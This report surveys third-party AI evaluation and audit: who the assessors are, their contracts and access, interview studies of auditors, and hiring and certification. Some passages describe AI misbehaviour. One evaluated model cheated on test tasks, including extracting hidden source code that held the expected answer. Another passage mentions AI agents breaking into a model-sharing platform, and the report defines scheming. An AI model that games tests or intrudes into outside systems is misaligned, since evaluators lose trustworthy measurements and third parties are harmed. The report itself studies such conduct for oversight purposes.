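# Professional Practice and Reporting Standards in Third-Party AI Evaluation and Audit

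## Who assesses AI systems from outside, and what their reports are for

In third-party AI evaluation and audit, people outside the companies that build AI systems test those systems and inspect the companies. Developers test their own models before release and publish results, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Outside assessors repeat some of that work, check the reasoning behind it, or test for things the developer did not. Customers, investors, insurers, regulators and the public rely on the assessors' reports because few of them could run the tests themselves.

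The practice is only a few years old. The earliest work that METR, a non-profit evaluator, lists in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is a March 2023 test of GPT-4 and Claude. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That began to change in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

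*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using outside assessors: many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and outsiders have good grounds to distrust companies that assess themselves. Anthropic gives the first reason for its own practice. It says some of its evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows that evidence to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. A Redwood Research staff member who writes as Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without implying wrongdoing, because the conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. Readers of such a report cannot check the evidence, so they have to judge the assessor by its competence, its access and the terms it accepted.

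### The assessors

The best-known outside assessors are small specialist organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it model access and free usage. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio tests for biological risks.

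The UK government runs the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), and the US government runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes have voluntary agreements with OpenAI, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. State bodies can bring national security expertise that private groups lack, but they do not certify AI systems as safe. The UK institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the name change, called the science too young for that.

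Consulting and audit firms make up a larger and less visible group. Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance goods and services in the UK, about 80 of them specialists. Some of the demand comes from laws such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms.

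Academics and other independent researchers often work without any arrangement. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind compared his current work with his earlier job as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems. Penetration testers have settled rules about whom to tell about a weakness and when, but Carlini said his procedure for flaws in AI models was to write a paper and post it online.

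*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading companies. One example involves the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, responded that it takes no funding from frontier labs (developers of the most capable models) and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these labs are well suited to evaluating the models.

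### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An audit is a formal assessment of a system or an organisation against stated criteria or claims, and it may rely on evaluations. Assurance, which includes audits, is the wider practice of measuring and communicating whether people can trust an AI system.

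For a car, measuring the stopping distance from 100 kilometres an hour is an evaluation. The yearly roadworthiness inspection is an audit, because a mechanic compares the brakes, tyres and lights with legal minimums and passes or fails the car. Assurance is everything that lets a buyer trust a used car without taking it apart, including the inspection certificate, the crash-test rating and the service history.

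Writers on AI distinguish these terms less strictly. Groves and colleagues note that many people use "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms, while Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and add "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. The choice of word matters because "audit" implies duties. After its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR objected in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to the idea that it had audited either model. Those exercises were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to inform release decisions.

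The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is too early to use the word "audit". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research would base outside assessments on such claims, which developers would first have to write down. If Cotra is right, most outside work on frontier models so far is evaluation or expert judgement, and the criteria needed for an audit are still missing.

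### First, second and third party

Groves and colleagues, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy & Technology in the United States, sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the company. In a first-party assessment, the company examines its own products or practices. A second-party assessor is external but has a contract with the company. A third-party assessor has no contract with the company. In other industries, governments sometimes appoint third-party assessors.

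On a strict reading, this moves most of the well-known third-party evaluations into the second-party class. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR listed up to September 2026, it marked 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no money for the partnership work, but a non-disclosure agreement is still a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample contract terms that refer to the outside assessor as "Supplier".

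Groves and colleagues concede that the line may not be clear-cut in practice, and most writers, including developers, use "third-party" for anyone outside the company. This report does the same, and notes where the developer pays the assessor or has it under contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that frontier companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. An assessor under contract could meet all of these conditions, so a contract alone does not necessarily settle whether an assessor is independent.

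### One assessment from start to finish

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation went through stages that most assessments of this kind share.

OpenAI chose the assessor. It invites outside experts to test its models and had worked with METR on them since GPT-4. The contract that followed was a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's sample terms give an idea of what assessors sign. Confidential information covers unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement, and the assessor must submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, whatever the results, and some decline.

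Then OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness (the software that surrounds the model in a test) and updated answers to a METR questionnaire. Such answers matter because an assessor cannot observe everything from outside. For GPT-5, OpenAI's replies to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Within METR, information about an unreleased model stays with the researchers directly involved, who refer to it only by codename, according to METR's account of its confidentiality rules (2026).

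METR had trouble estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

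METR therefore relied on other evidence for its conclusions, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not make fully automated AI research possible. Some assessors also send the developer early findings while drafting their conclusions. Sato, a METR employee, mentioned in an online discussion that METR gave OpenAI an interim report before the GPT-5 report came out.

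OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to review and approve the text before METR published it on its own website. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The edits developers request at this stage can be small. During an earlier review of OpenAI's methods, METR (2025) removed a reference to differences between a published paper and its draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

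### Where the reports appear

The public, including customers, journalists and rival developers, may see an outside finding only as a one-paragraph summary in the developer's system card. The evaluator's own report, if there is one, tells researchers and policy staff more about the method. The two documents do not always give the same details. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato agreed that METR should have specified it and pointed to the system card, which was clearer.

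A statutory audit report serves the readers lawmakers had in mind. Under Local Law 144, employers publish a summary of the bias audit, which job applicants and city officials can consult. Other reports stay private. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company received its own confidential report. According to METR's posts, as copied in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. Brundage and colleagues want a similar division for audits, with full reports for boards, executives and some regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else.

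Some outside reports assess another report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and other internal data, so it could do a check that someone with only the public version could not.

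### How a correct result can mislead

Suppose a report correctly states that a model failed all twenty tasks in a test of hacking skill. If the evaluator could use only the public version, the model's safeguards may have blocked tasks it was able to do. For this reason, OpenAI (2026) has outside testers lower the safeguards in some cyber evaluations, but those results do not describe how the public version behaves. The test may also have been too short to find everything the model can do. The AI Security Institute says that its quickest automated tests, which take a few days, give low confidence that they have found the most a model can do; its deepest ones take several weeks. And if the developer paid for the work and could veto publication, the report may leave out other results. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead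 when reported selectively, and they propose an "audit card", a standard template for the missing context.

That context should also include the stage of development at which the test took place. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. An evaluator could have accurately reported no problems in the final version.

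### Evidence about the assessors

Outsiders learn about this work from interviews, surveys of documents and individual cases. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts. Published reports seldom explain why an auditor accepted a contract clause, or what two practitioners mean by the same word. Interviews can bring this out, but 15 people are too few to show how common a practice is.

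Document surveys can count only what reports disclose. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how thoroughly they described the circumstances in which they were produced. A lack of review would earn full marks on that item if it was disclosed in a report and justified. A careful test may also score low because it was poorly written up.

Reports on individual cases give the most detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which METR could disclose because it had secured the right to do so. Few assessors publish their terms in such detail, so the cases on record probably overrepresent the more open arrangements, and they would not include an assessment that a developer blocked altogether.

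## What auditors and evaluators say in interviews

Three interview studies published in 2024 and 2025 asked assessors about their work. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) is based on interviews with corporate auditors, who check how companies in sectors such as finance, insurance and healthcare build and use AI. Groves and colleagues interviewed a mixed group that included auditors, standards writers and people who certify auditors. Staufer and colleagues, whose paper is about reports on frontier models, interviewed people who design, run or use evaluations. The corporate auditors and the model evaluators have many of the same complaints, although the causes often differ.

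### Whom the researchers interviewed

In June 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini presented *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a predecessor to the three studies. It is a field scan of algorithm auditing, meaning a broad survey of who works in the field and how. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites it among several scans that found that auditors had no shared standards, tools or protections, and that the field was fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. Protections matter because researchers who probe AI models can lose their access or face legal threats. According to Schiff and colleagues, the auditors in the 2022 scan referred to effectively no standards, while their own interviewees named dozens of regulations, emerging standards and frameworks, which they count as progress. But they were still interviewing when the scan came out, so the difference may be due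 as much to whom each team asked as to any change in the field.

Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. They had invited 100 people, found through LinkedIn, company websites and their own contacts. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes and covered why companies request audits, what auditors do, whom they consult, how they measure success and what obstacles they face. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, mostly under contract, and the other five audited their own systems. More than half of the 23 organisations were start-ups. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the study describes auditing before most companies had chatbots.

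Groves and colleagues held their 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. They asked what AI assurance is for, what a professionalised industry could contribute to it, and what it needs to work well. They sought participants from auditing firms, model evaluators, standards bodies and providers of training or certification, as well as people who had come to AI from fields such as privacy. Only two of the 15 appear in the participant list as model evaluators, though two others stayed anonymous. The named participants include the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which both train and certify AI auditors, and METR's head of policy.

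The interviews in *Audit Cards* were shorter, at 30 minutes. Staufer and colleagues chose ten experts for their familiarity with evaluations, but the findings draw on only eight. The other two had spoken off the record, and the researchers could not confirm before publication what they could attribute to them. Of the eight, four built or supported evaluations at third-party organisations, one built them at a frontier model developer, and three worked on policy, one of them in government. The questions depended on the person's role, so evaluation developers were asked about training and assumptions, and report writers about what to publish. The interview guide also includes a question for managers about how easily they could mislead people with evaluation results, but the paper reports no answers to it.

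Later studies questioned related groups. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit model developers in September 2025, asking why developers do or do not evaluate and report effects such as bias, privacy loss and environmental cost. Their answers give the view of those whose models outsiders assess. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes a much larger survey, with 128 valid responses, about audits of whether AI systems stay reliable when conditions change. The survey asked engineers, data scientists, auditors and others about 43 requirements taken from the research literature. Many respondents had little or no experience of such audits, so the results are better evidence of what technical staff think an audit should contain than of what auditors do.

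Larger samples would not close some of the gaps in this evidence. Two-thirds of the people Schiff and colleagues approached did not take part, and nobody knows how their work differs from that of the third who did. The study also counts quotations rather than people. Of 324 quotations about why companies want audits, 104 mention regulation, but one interviewee can supply several of those, so the figure does not mean that a third of auditors see regulation as a reason. Interviewees may also have a stake in their answers. Several of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested that their own organisation was best placed to develop standards, and many said the same about certifying auditors.

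Confidentiality affects who speaks and what they can say. Schiff and colleagues let every participant redact passages because the material could be sensitive for employers and clients. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audit reports on social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, notes that interviewing the auditors may be infeasible because they have signed non-disclosure agreements. Auditors with the strictest contracts are probably missing from all of these studies, and those who did take part could hardly describe a finding that a client had suppressed. A shortage of such accounts in the interviews would not be evidence that suppression is rare.

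### Competence

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed on the purpose of assurance and on the need for technical, legal and risk management expertise.

Technical expertise means knowing enough data science and statistics to test a system and interpret the results. One interviewee had worked with data scientists from finance, where firms have long evaluated the models they rely on, and found their methods useful in other areas. Legal expertise includes being able to turn a law's requirements into something an engineer can test. Risk management means identifying threats to a company's goals and judging how serious they are. People with this background tend to know the difference between preparing a client for an audit and carrying one out. For example, someone who has cleaned a client's data for an audit can no longer audit that data independently.

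Hardly anyone is an expert in all three, so the interviewees preferred a team of specialists to a generalist who knows a little of each. The auditors in Schiff and colleagues' study already worked this way in 2022. Their organisations had backgrounds in consulting, auditing, data or quality management, and a project lead would call in data scientists, lawyers, ethicists or privacy experts as needed. But a small firm may not be able to afford all these people, as Groves and colleagues point out. The specialists also have to understand each other. For example, a lawyer must explain a legal doctrine well enough for an engineer to measure whether a system complies with it. Clients can have the same difficulty. One of the 2022 auditors said the real success of a project was getting the client's data scientists and compliance staff to talk to each other.

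Interviewees disagreed about what auditors should do with this expertise. Those from fields like financial services wanted "audit" used only in its precise regulatory sense, while others found the word convenient for explaining their services to clients. Many described evaluating systems as part of assurance but defined "evaluation" differently. Groves and colleagues concluded that "AI assurance" does not refer to a coherent set of activities. One interviewee said this was because the necessary skills depend on the claim an auditor wants to verify and on the available evidence. To test whether a system allocates housing fairly, for instance, a team needs someone who knows how bias arises in housing markets.

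The skills auditors need also depend on the type of system. For older predictive models, auditors know the common risks, such as bias, and have reasonably well-established tests for them. Generative models can answer the same question differently each time and have many possible uses, so testers need to be good at writing and varying prompts. Frontier models add possible dangers such as deception or help with chemical and biological weapons, which require other specialists. In the winter of 2024–25, one interviewee said that the methods for evaluating agents, AI systems that act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If this rough estimate is anywhere near right, a good record in bias audits is weak evidence that someone can evaluate a frontier model, and the corporate auditors' views on training may not apply to that work either.

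Among model evaluators, reputation largely takes the place that qualifications have in other professions. Three of the eight people in Staufer and colleagues' analysis said that the field judges evaluators informally, by their reputation and by impressions of their past work. This can work well enough for insiders while the field is small, but an insurer or regulator new to the field has no such impressions to rely on. Staufer and colleagues expect details about the auditor to matter more as the market grows.

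### Unclear rules and imperfect standards

In 2022, the corporate auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues complained most often about limited or uncertain regulation, the subject of 42 of the 161 quotations about challenges. Clients asked how to interpret new laws, and auditors had to reply that regulators had not decided. There were no standard tests even for a familiar problem like algorithmic bias, so many auditors wrote their own frameworks, software and report templates. One internal auditor at a Canadian organisation had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each model fair or unfair, but gave up the idea after reading the literature.

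The auditors interviewed concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results). They most commonly listed risks and checked models, often by testing whether a system's decisions disadvantaged some groups. They seldom consulted the public or the groups a system might harm, and spent far more time with the client's technical staff. Schiff and colleagues think this narrow focus reflects regulators' emphasis on technical risks. Clients also helped set the scope, and usually wanted checks that matched the regulations they expected.

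Clearer rules would not necessarily widen the focus. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the metric for its bias audits, the impact ratio, which compares how a hiring tool treats different groups. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought it a poor measure of the risks. One objected that the audit does not measure accuracy, so a tool could pass even if it chose the wrong candidates from every group.

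Interviewees had a different objection to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It often requires only that a process exist, and an auditor pointed out that a company could meet some criteria with either a tiny effort or an enormous one. If one could "build a Walmart between the two", the auditor said, the criterion was not much use. The standard also applies to every industry, so two auditors of similar banks can interpret it differently.

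These interviewees agreed most on the need for common standards. With a standard, the auditor knows what to look for, the company knows what to provide, and customers can compare two systems assessed in the same way. A standard can also protect an auditor's independence, because a finding based on an outside criterion is harder to dismiss as the auditor's opinion. The interviewees disagreed about what to do while good standards are lacking. Some welcomed imperfect ones, including the New York law, because they at least make audits normal. Others feared that weak standards would turn audits into a formality and damage the profession's credibility. As a middle course, one auditor suggested writing templates for common uses such as hiring or content moderation, where people already understand the main concerns, and adapting them to similar uses later.

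In both studies, interviewees named regulation as a main reason companies pay for audits. In 2022 they mentioned the EU's AI Act more than any other law, and reputation was the second most common motive. By early 2025, most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted how far they could rely on regulation, because governments were moving towards deregulation. They hoped demand would also come from companies that buy AI systems and want to limit their legal risk.

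Such pressures also affect what developers choose to test. One developer who spoke to Reuel and colleagues in September 2025 said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." The company tested intensively for offensive and toxic content because it could cause embarrassment. In 2022, bias had been near the top of the corporate auditors' list of audit topics. The two groups do different work, so the difference does not prove a trend, but the 2022 list may well be out of date.

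### Certification

Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of certification for assessors or accreditation for their organisations. They expected it to help competent assessors stand out and give clients more confidence in hiring them. An interviewee from a multinational consulting firm said the firm had asked a smaller company it worked with to go through a demanding certification process. Once certified, the smaller company could also do business with many of the firm's competitors.

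The interviewees disagreed about who should issue the certificates. Many proposed their own organisations, but they generally accepted that a government or a national accreditation scheme should back the system. One suggested the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which already accredits bodies such as medical laboratories. Two wanted regulators to act against certified people who break professional norms. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body, self-interested actors could capture the industry.

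Several interviewees doubted that certificates would mean much. One who was personally invested in certification admitted that some certificates "just look nice" and that outsiders cannot easily tell them from those that imply ability. Others noted that experienced people have little reason to get another credential. Groves and colleagues add that if the best practitioners don't get certified, a certificate could even become a sign that its holder lacks experience. They also warn that someone with a general certificate might feel qualified to approve a medical or financial system without knowing that sector.

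The speed of AI development makes certification requirements harder to write. One interviewee said they have to be general enough to stay relevant as the field changes and precise enough to be meaningful. One proposal was to have several levels of certification, with separate ones for newcomers and experienced practitioners, which would also leave room for specialists. But certifiers first have to agree on what a competent assessor can do, and the interviewees had not yet done so. This is even harder for frontier models because the evaluation methods that candidates would be tested on are still being developed.

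### Time and preparation

A corporate audit in 2022 could take from a few weeks to more than a year, and the main causes of delay were on the client's side. Many of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed described companies that had no list of their AI models and could not say where a model's data had come from or who had made the important decisions about the model. Some clients had no budget for AI ethics work. Auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to set up basic records, then had to find the right employees and wait for answers. One said their clients were "nowhere near ready" for an audit. Most of the staff shortages in this study were at the clients rather than the auditing firms.

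Checking later for improvement was also complicated. One auditor said that clients had stopped using several of the systems the firm had audited. For systems still in use, the field had changed so much that the previous year's metrics were no longer adequate.

Three interviewees in Staufer and colleagues' paper said that the timing of a model evaluation, and of access to each version of the model, often conflicts with the developer's wish to develop and release quickly. The interviewee who worked at a frontier developer added that this chaos makes it hard even to measure the time and other resources that went into an evaluation. Four interviewees said that evaluators would welcome guidance on timing before the work begins.

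*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains why short tests give less confidence. With brief access before release, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses through simple prompts and red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour). With longer access, they can also design tests for the particular model and fix faults in those tests. Longer access requires more supervision from the developer and may delay the release. The comparison is an analysis rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the number of evaluators stays the same, so longer access means more hours of expert work.

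Brundage and colleagues observe that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that limits on time and information still raised questions in late 2026 about the quality of evaluators' methods and the strength of their findings, even after Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to embedding evaluators.

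Frontier evaluators and corporate auditors both want more time. Evaluators could use an extra month to build better tests, while auditors might spend it waiting for clients to find their data.

### Who reads the reports

Almost every audit in Schiff and colleagues' study ended with a technical report, and almost all of the readers worked for the client. Some reports were for data scientists and others for business leaders. Publication was mostly hypothetical, and the auditor did not decide whether to publish. One auditor imagined writing an internal report and then editing it to suit the company's website or a regulator.

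These auditors often had no clear way to tell whether an audit had succeeded. Some judged success by a completed report or a reduction in measured bias. Others considered an audit successful only once the client acted on the recommendations. Several were intrigued by the question because they had never thought about it explicitly.

Reports on frontier models more often become public, but Staufer and colleagues' interviewees thought that these too mainly reach specialists. Other evaluators use them to reproduce tests and to improve elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Policymakers, who have less time and technical knowledge, often read them only at a high level. The paper attributes this view of policymakers to two people, a policy researcher and someone who supports the running of evaluations. It does not cite its government interviewee on this, so the view comes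 largely from people who write for policymakers or work alongside them.

Many reports do not describe how the organisation selected and trained its evaluators. Staufer and colleagues say this is partly because writers lack time and partly because they believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. Both reasons come from a single interviewee, the one at the frontier developer. A third-party evaluator might have mentioned other reasons, such as contract terms.

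Developers who spoke to Reuel and colleagues about gaps in their own reports gave a wider range of reasons. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Others mentioned a shortage of research staff and the lack of meaningful tests for many social effects. These developers were explaining missing results rather than missing details about evaluators, but their answers suggest that a shortage of time is only part of the explanation. The researchers caution that their sample was small and did not represent smaller organisations or countries outside Europe and North America.

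Some recent studies ask readers of audits and evaluations what they need to know. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports sessions in which four practitioners who evaluate AI in e-commerce looked at audit records and thought aloud about what they would need to know before acting on a finding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, draws on 12 interviews that covered what technical and policy staff need when they interpret such results. Both samples are small, and the second was recruited through the researchers' own networks, but the studies use readers' own accounts rather than writers' assumptions about them.

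### Dependence on the assessed company

Corporate auditors need clients, and many also sell other services. In Schiff and colleagues' interviews, auditors and clients often renegotiated the scope and length of the work, and external auditors hoped for further contracts combining auditing with consulting. Clients had asked several auditors to build their own models that performed better or showed less bias. The risk management experts in the later study wanted auditors to recognise and avoid this kind of double role.

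Many of the 2022 interviewees said their work might not be "true" auditing. Schiff and colleagues agree that most external audits of AI did not yet meet criteria drawn from financial auditing, such as independence and open reporting. They consider it too early to call this a failure, because someone has to develop the methods before a more independent profession can use them.

Frontier evaluators depend on developers mainly for access. METR, for instance, can turn down a developer's money, but it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Two of Staufer and colleagues' interviewees stressed that developers grant access to proprietary models voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues likewise describe evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose not to invite that evaluator again. Better professional training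 or certification would do little to change this.

Some interviewees wanted a legal remedy. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that annual audits should become mandatory from 2027, which would leave time to train enough auditors and encourage companies to keep their records in order. Another, who had seen a legal requirement take effect, was less enthusiastic. This auditor thought that the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that only very large firms could meet them, and that most of the work had gone to the Big Four accounting and consulting firms.

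## Hiring, courses, certificates and accreditation

Employers and training companies, more than any licensing body, decide who gets to evaluate or audit AI systems. People who test frontier models usually get the job by passing the employer's practical tests. Corporate auditors often come from another profession, such as law or banking, and take a course in AI. The UK government wants to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession, but nobody has yet settled what its members should know.

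### How evaluators get hired

METR gives the most weight to work tests, according to its early 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Its *Careers* page says the process usually includes a coding screen, one or more take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and about two days of trial work in person, though not every candidate completes every step. METR generally pays for the tests and the trial. A general notice from 2023, still among the advertisements METR (2026) had online in June, mentions a trial of one to four weeks, but METR seems to have shortened the trial since.

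Apollo Research has a similar process. Its *Careers at Apollo* describes a half-hour call, a take-home task that resembles the job and takes up to two and a half hours, typically three one-hour interviews, and a final interview with the leadership. Candidates for a contract post had three hours to turn an existing evaluation into a three-minute demonstration, according to Apollo's *Evals Demonstration Engineer (Contract)*. The head of AI governance was one of the interviewers, so Apollo was apparently looking for someone who could explain evaluations to people outside the field.

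Technical applicants to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, according to AISI's *Careers* page. The criteria in *Research Scientist/Research Engineer- Safeguards*, an AISI advertisement online in April 2025, included choosing research problems, writing code efficiently, and knowing how developers design and train frontier models. Applicants also needed to know about evaluations and AI safety research, and to write and speak well. AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* states that AI tools may summarise applications and help staff prioritise them, but people make every decision.

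Most of these employers want machine learning engineers. For its main research opening in June 2026, improving and running existing evaluations, METR wanted software engineering and the ability to get research done more than skill in research science. METR also sought an engineer to maintain the cloud systems on which evaluations run. It required at least eight years of experience with such systems, but familiarity with AI safety was only desirable. Apollo wants its researchers to have worked directly on topics such as scheming or deception. In *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 advertisement for people to attack the safeguards of frontier models, AISI looks for publications in leading machine learning conferences or journals.

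The US government's centre, CAISI, has a wider mix of specialists than the other three employers. Its careers page lists experts in cybersecurity and biological security, as well as measurement scientists, whom the others do not mention. One CAISI team checks benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is said to measure. An evaluation team needs this skill as well as the separate skill of getting tests to run reliably.

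METR, Apollo and AISI do not ask for an auditing qualification in any of these documents. Apollo looks for a record of finished work that "speaks louder than credentials". This makes sense for an employer that can watch a candidate work for several hours or days, since a certificate would add little. But a certificate could still be useful to people who read an evaluation, because they never see how the evaluators did in their work tests.

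Apollo also asks applicants for an "authentic motivation" to work on AI safety, including the risks of scheming and loss of control. People who believe a danger is real may look for it more carefully, but they may also be too ready to find it. Apollo seems aware of this, because it also wants people who stay open to other explanations and do not favour a particular conclusion. Critics usually worry that outside assessors will be too lenient because they depend on developers. Selecting for concern about AI risk could make them too harsh instead, and both effects are hard to measure from outside.

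### Pay, security rules and former employers

METR advertised its main research job in June 2026 at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. It describes its salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. AISI's September advertisement offered £65,000 to £145,000, plus a large pension contribution. Even the top of AISI's range is well below the bottom of METR's. The UK government can pay this much only by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary civil service salary, and at the top level the allowance is almost half of the total. To attract applicants, AISI also offers access to unreleased models and the chance to influence government policy.

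CAISI used direct-hire authority to advertise for someone to evaluate biological AI models, citing a "severe shortage of candidates" in the notice. It used the same authority in February 2026 to look for staff to assess frontier models. For senior posts, it wanted advanced expertise in machine learning or software engineering, and experience designing research methods and leading technical teams.

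By the end of September, none of the centre's six teams was hiring. Its careers page, updated on 30 September, gives no reason. The page also calls the centre CAISSI and uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI". The day before the update, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Outsiders may still be able to work with the centre through guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with non-profits, both of which were mentioned on an earlier CAISI page.

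CAISI, the US body, hires only US citizens. AISI, its UK counterpart, can give technical jobs to people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but some posts need security clearance. The two common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Clearance lets evaluators work with national security specialists on subjects such as biological weapons, but requiring it excludes many foreign researchers from a field that already has too few people.

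AISI tells applicants that their colleagues would include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and that they might work with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. Former employees know how developers work, but they may also have friends at the companies they assess or still own shares in them. AISI's advertisement describes criminal record checks and security clearance in some detail but does not mention shares, although the general Civil Service Code applies to AISI staff. The advertisement also gives no figures on how many people have moved between developers and AISI.

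### What evaluators learn on the job

These employers pay for training but do not publish a syllabus. METR has a budget for courses, conferences and education in AI safety. AISI gives staff five days off a year for learning, as well as a yearly stipend. Apollo offers no internships, but its staff mentor people in AI safety fellowships, a common way for newcomers to get research experience. CAISI's measurement team takes part in a research associateship programme run through the US National Academies, which accepts applications in February and August.

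None of this shows what a new evaluator learns about conflicts of interest, confidential information or writing up results. The employers may well teach these things internally. METR, for instance, has detailed confidentiality rules and tells applicants that it values honesty about results that "go against the grain". But evaluators at different organisations have no common training in professional conduct, so readers cannot assume they follow the same rules.

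### Courses for auditors

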